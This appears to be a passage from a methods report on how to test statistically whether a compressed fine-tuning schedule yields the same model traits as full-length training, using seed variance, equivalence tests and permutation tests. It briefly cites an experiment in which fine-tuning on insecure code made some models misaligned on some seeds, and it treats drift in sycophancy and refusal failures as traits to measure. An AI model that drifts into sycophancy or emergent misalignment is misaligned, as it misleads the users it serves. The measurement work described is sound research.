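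All the runs in a compression study start from the same pretrained model, so 0.984 is the more relevant baseline, and none of the 75 pairs behind it fell below 0.966. A correlation of only 0.90 between a compressed endpoint and full-length ones would be a strong sign of change, even if their averages were equal. The 0.811 figure is a reason not to generalise from one starting model. More fine-tuning seeds cannot show whether compression would have the same effect on a model from another pretraining run, so a claim about schedules in general needs several starting models.

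### Other traits and other training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B using LoRA, with three seeds each. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge-test scores did. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another. Even averages over three seeds correlated only moderately (0.49 and 0.59) with the biases of the original fine-tuned models, though those models had undergone full fine-tuning, so the seed was not the only difference.

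In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their reasoning test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. A laboratory therefore can't measure the seed spread of one trait and assume that the rest of the value profile has the same spread.

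The spread between seeds can't be taken from another experiment either. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a spread of only 0.3 points in task accuracy over three training runs of its method. Results varied far more in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on insecure code, where only two of twelve models were misaligned on both seeds.

Churn between seeds is the baseline for churn between schedules. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older language model with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by no more than half a percentage point, yet two runs typically disagreed on 5% of the answers.

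A standard deviation describes seed effects poorly when runs fall into separate groups. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that about one run in three fails badly, though three runs are too few to tell. In another experiment, small models trained repeatedly on whichever of their own answers a judge preferred. In one set of runs that differed only in seed, a trait grew in some models and shrank in others, so the average describes none of them. A deployed assistant that helps produce its own training data may have a similar feedback loop, which could make its possible outcomes more varied than those of laboratory runs on a recorded stream.

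Using the same seed for a full-length run and a compressed run will probably not cancel the noise. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. After post-training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds. The runs diverged because of tiny differences in the order of parallel calculations on the graphics chips. In short fine-tuning tests, the losses of two runs with the same seed diverged from the third step. The full-length and compressed schedules also group the examples differently, so a shared seed would not give them the same sequence of batches.

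With a recorded stream, the seed should shuffle examples only within each week, because a full-length run has to keep the weeks in order. The seed can also set the initial LoRA matrices. Shuffling only within weeks may make results vary less across seeds than in experiments that shuffle all the data.

### The number of runs for an equivalence test

To pass the two one-sided tests, the observed difference between the schedules has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both margins. With n runs of each schedule and a seed standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of passing with no true difference, the margin m must again be about 2.926 standard errors, which leaves a 10% risk of failing on each side. Setting m = 2.926σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

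n = 2 × 2.926² × (σ/m)² ≈ 17.1 × (σ/m)².

If a full-length run takes a day and a half, the requirements are:

| Margin | Runs of each schedule | Time for the full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seed standard deviations | 5 | 7.5 days |
| 1 seed standard deviation | 18 | 27 days |
| 0.5 seed standard deviations | 69 | 103.5 days |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. A 2-point margin on refusal failures would require 19 runs of each schedule, given the 2.1-point standard deviation that Chang and colleagues measured.

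Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a similar calculation for detecting a difference in task accuracy. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power, they needed about 11 seeds for each version of the training to detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2. They lacked the resources for either. At equal power, an equivalence test needs slightly more runs than a test for a difference the size of the margin.

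The formula also assumes that compression has no effect, so it may give too few runs. If the true difference were half the margin, an equivalence test with a margin of one standard deviation would need about 50 runs of each schedule instead of 18. Testing several traits also raises the number. With ten independent traits and no true differences, an 80% chance that all ten pass requires about 31 runs of each schedule instead of 18.

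Very small experiments face a further problem, because they have to estimate σ from the same few runs. The test then uses a larger critical value, 2.13 instead of 1.645 for three runs of each schedule, and the estimated standard error may itself be far too high or too low. With this correction, an experiment with an 80% chance of passing can certify only these margins:

- about 4.6 standard deviations with two runs of each schedule
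- about 2.9 with three
- about 2.4 with four.

Five runs give a 78% chance of passing at a margin of two standard deviations, so six would be safer. The correction makes little difference with 18 or 69 runs.

Three seeds are common in fine-tuning research. If sycophancy scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, three runs of each schedule can show that the schedules agree to within about 6 points. If six months of training raises sycophancy by 6 points, a compressed run that produced no drift would differ from the full-length run by 6 points, which is at the edge of that margin. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup. This is sensible for noticing that seeds matter, but two runs are too few to support a useful claim of equivalence.

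The two schedules don't need equal numbers of runs. If their seed spreads are equal, the variance of the difference is σ²(1/n_F + 1/n_C), where n_F and n_C are the numbers of full-length and compressed runs. Twelve full-length runs and 36 compressed ones give the same precision as 18 of each. This saves nine days of full-length training but adds 18 afternoons of compressed training. The laboratory needs at least ten full-length runs to match that precision, however many compressed runs it adds.

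### Distances within and between schedules

CKA, churn, the distance between weights and the distance between value profiles each compare a pair of models, so they don't produce a separate score for each run. For these metrics, the laboratory can check whether runs from different schedules are further apart than runs from the same schedule.

Three runs of each schedule form 15 pairs, of which three are both full-length, three are both compressed and nine are mixed. The test statistic is

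T = average distance between schedules − average distance within schedules.

If both schedules lead to the same distribution of endpoints, T should be close to zero. Each run appears in five of the 15 distances, so the distances are not independent and an ordinary test would overstate the evidence for a difference. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels of whole runs. The laboratory computes T for every way of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. The p-value is the share of divisions with a T at least as large as the T from the actual grouping.

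With three runs of each schedule, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to label full-length. Swapping the two labels leaves T unchanged, so only ten divisions are distinct, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. The test therefore cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however different the schedules are. Four runs of each schedule give 35 distinct divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.029, and five runs of each give 126 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.008.

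Itzhak and colleagues used distances of this kind to study what shapes models' cognitive biases. When they grouped models by starting model, the average distance was 1.183 within groups and 1.327 between them. When they grouped models by fine-tuning data, the distances were 1.235 and 1.282, and the clustering was not significant in permutation tests. When they replaced the 32 average bias scores with 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, grouping by data became significant on two measures of clustering but still explained less than the starting model. A laboratory that compares only average trait scores might likewise miss an effect of compression that is visible in the scores for individual questions.

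Enough separate runs can also reveal an effect smaller than the range between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that leaving out a second phase of training was associated with 6.9 points higher accuracy, less than the 7.7-point range among their three seeds. The effect was still statistically significant in a permutation test on 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

A large p-value from a permutation test does not prove equivalence. Squared distances between profiles of trait scores are more useful for supporting an equivalence claim. The average squared distance between runs on different schedules, minus the mean of the two within-schedule averages, estimates the squared distance between the schedules' average profiles. Suppose the averages are 8 for pairs of full-length runs, 12 for pairs of compressed runs and 14 for mixed pairs. The estimate is then 14 − 10 = 4, so the average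 profiles are about 2 points apart. The laboratory can put a confidence interval on this distance by resampling whole runs, then compare the interval's upper end with an equivalence margin. The gap between 8 and 12 also suggests that compression makes the outcome more variable, which the distance between average profiles would not show.

### A staged plan

The laboratory starts with the cheapest step, which is to test one full-length endpoint about ten times, with new answers and new judge ratings each time, to measure the noise of the test itself. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the seed standard deviation turns out to be 2, the noise adds a quarter to the variance of each run's score and therefore a quarter to the number of runs needed. Using four times as many answers would cut the extra to about 6%, and usually costs much less than more training.

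The next step is a pilot of perhaps five full-length and five compressed runs. Each run has to be complete, because the spread between seeds can change during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models pretrained with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Fine-tuning may follow another pattern, but the spread after one week of data is a poor guide to the spread after 26 weeks.

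The pilot gives only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs in two groups of five give a narrower interval, from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. To guard against an underestimate, the laboratory can plan with 1.3 times the pilot's standard deviation, which would be high enough in about 80% of pilots.

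The laboratory then sets the margin before looking at the difference between the schedules. If the margin is a quarter of a 6-point drift in sycophancy, it is 1.5 points. With a pilot standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives 31 runs of each schedule, and the more cautious estimate raises this to 52. The pilot runs can count towards the total if the laboratory has used them only to estimate the spread and the drift.

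Fifty-two full-length runs would take 78 days on one set of machines, almost as long as the sixty-run study that compression was meant to shorten. Validation on this scale makes sense only if the laboratory will reuse the compressed schedule in many later experiments on similar data. A laboratory that has to stop earlier can still report the confidence interval for the difference, but if the interval extends past the margin, the result is inconclusive.
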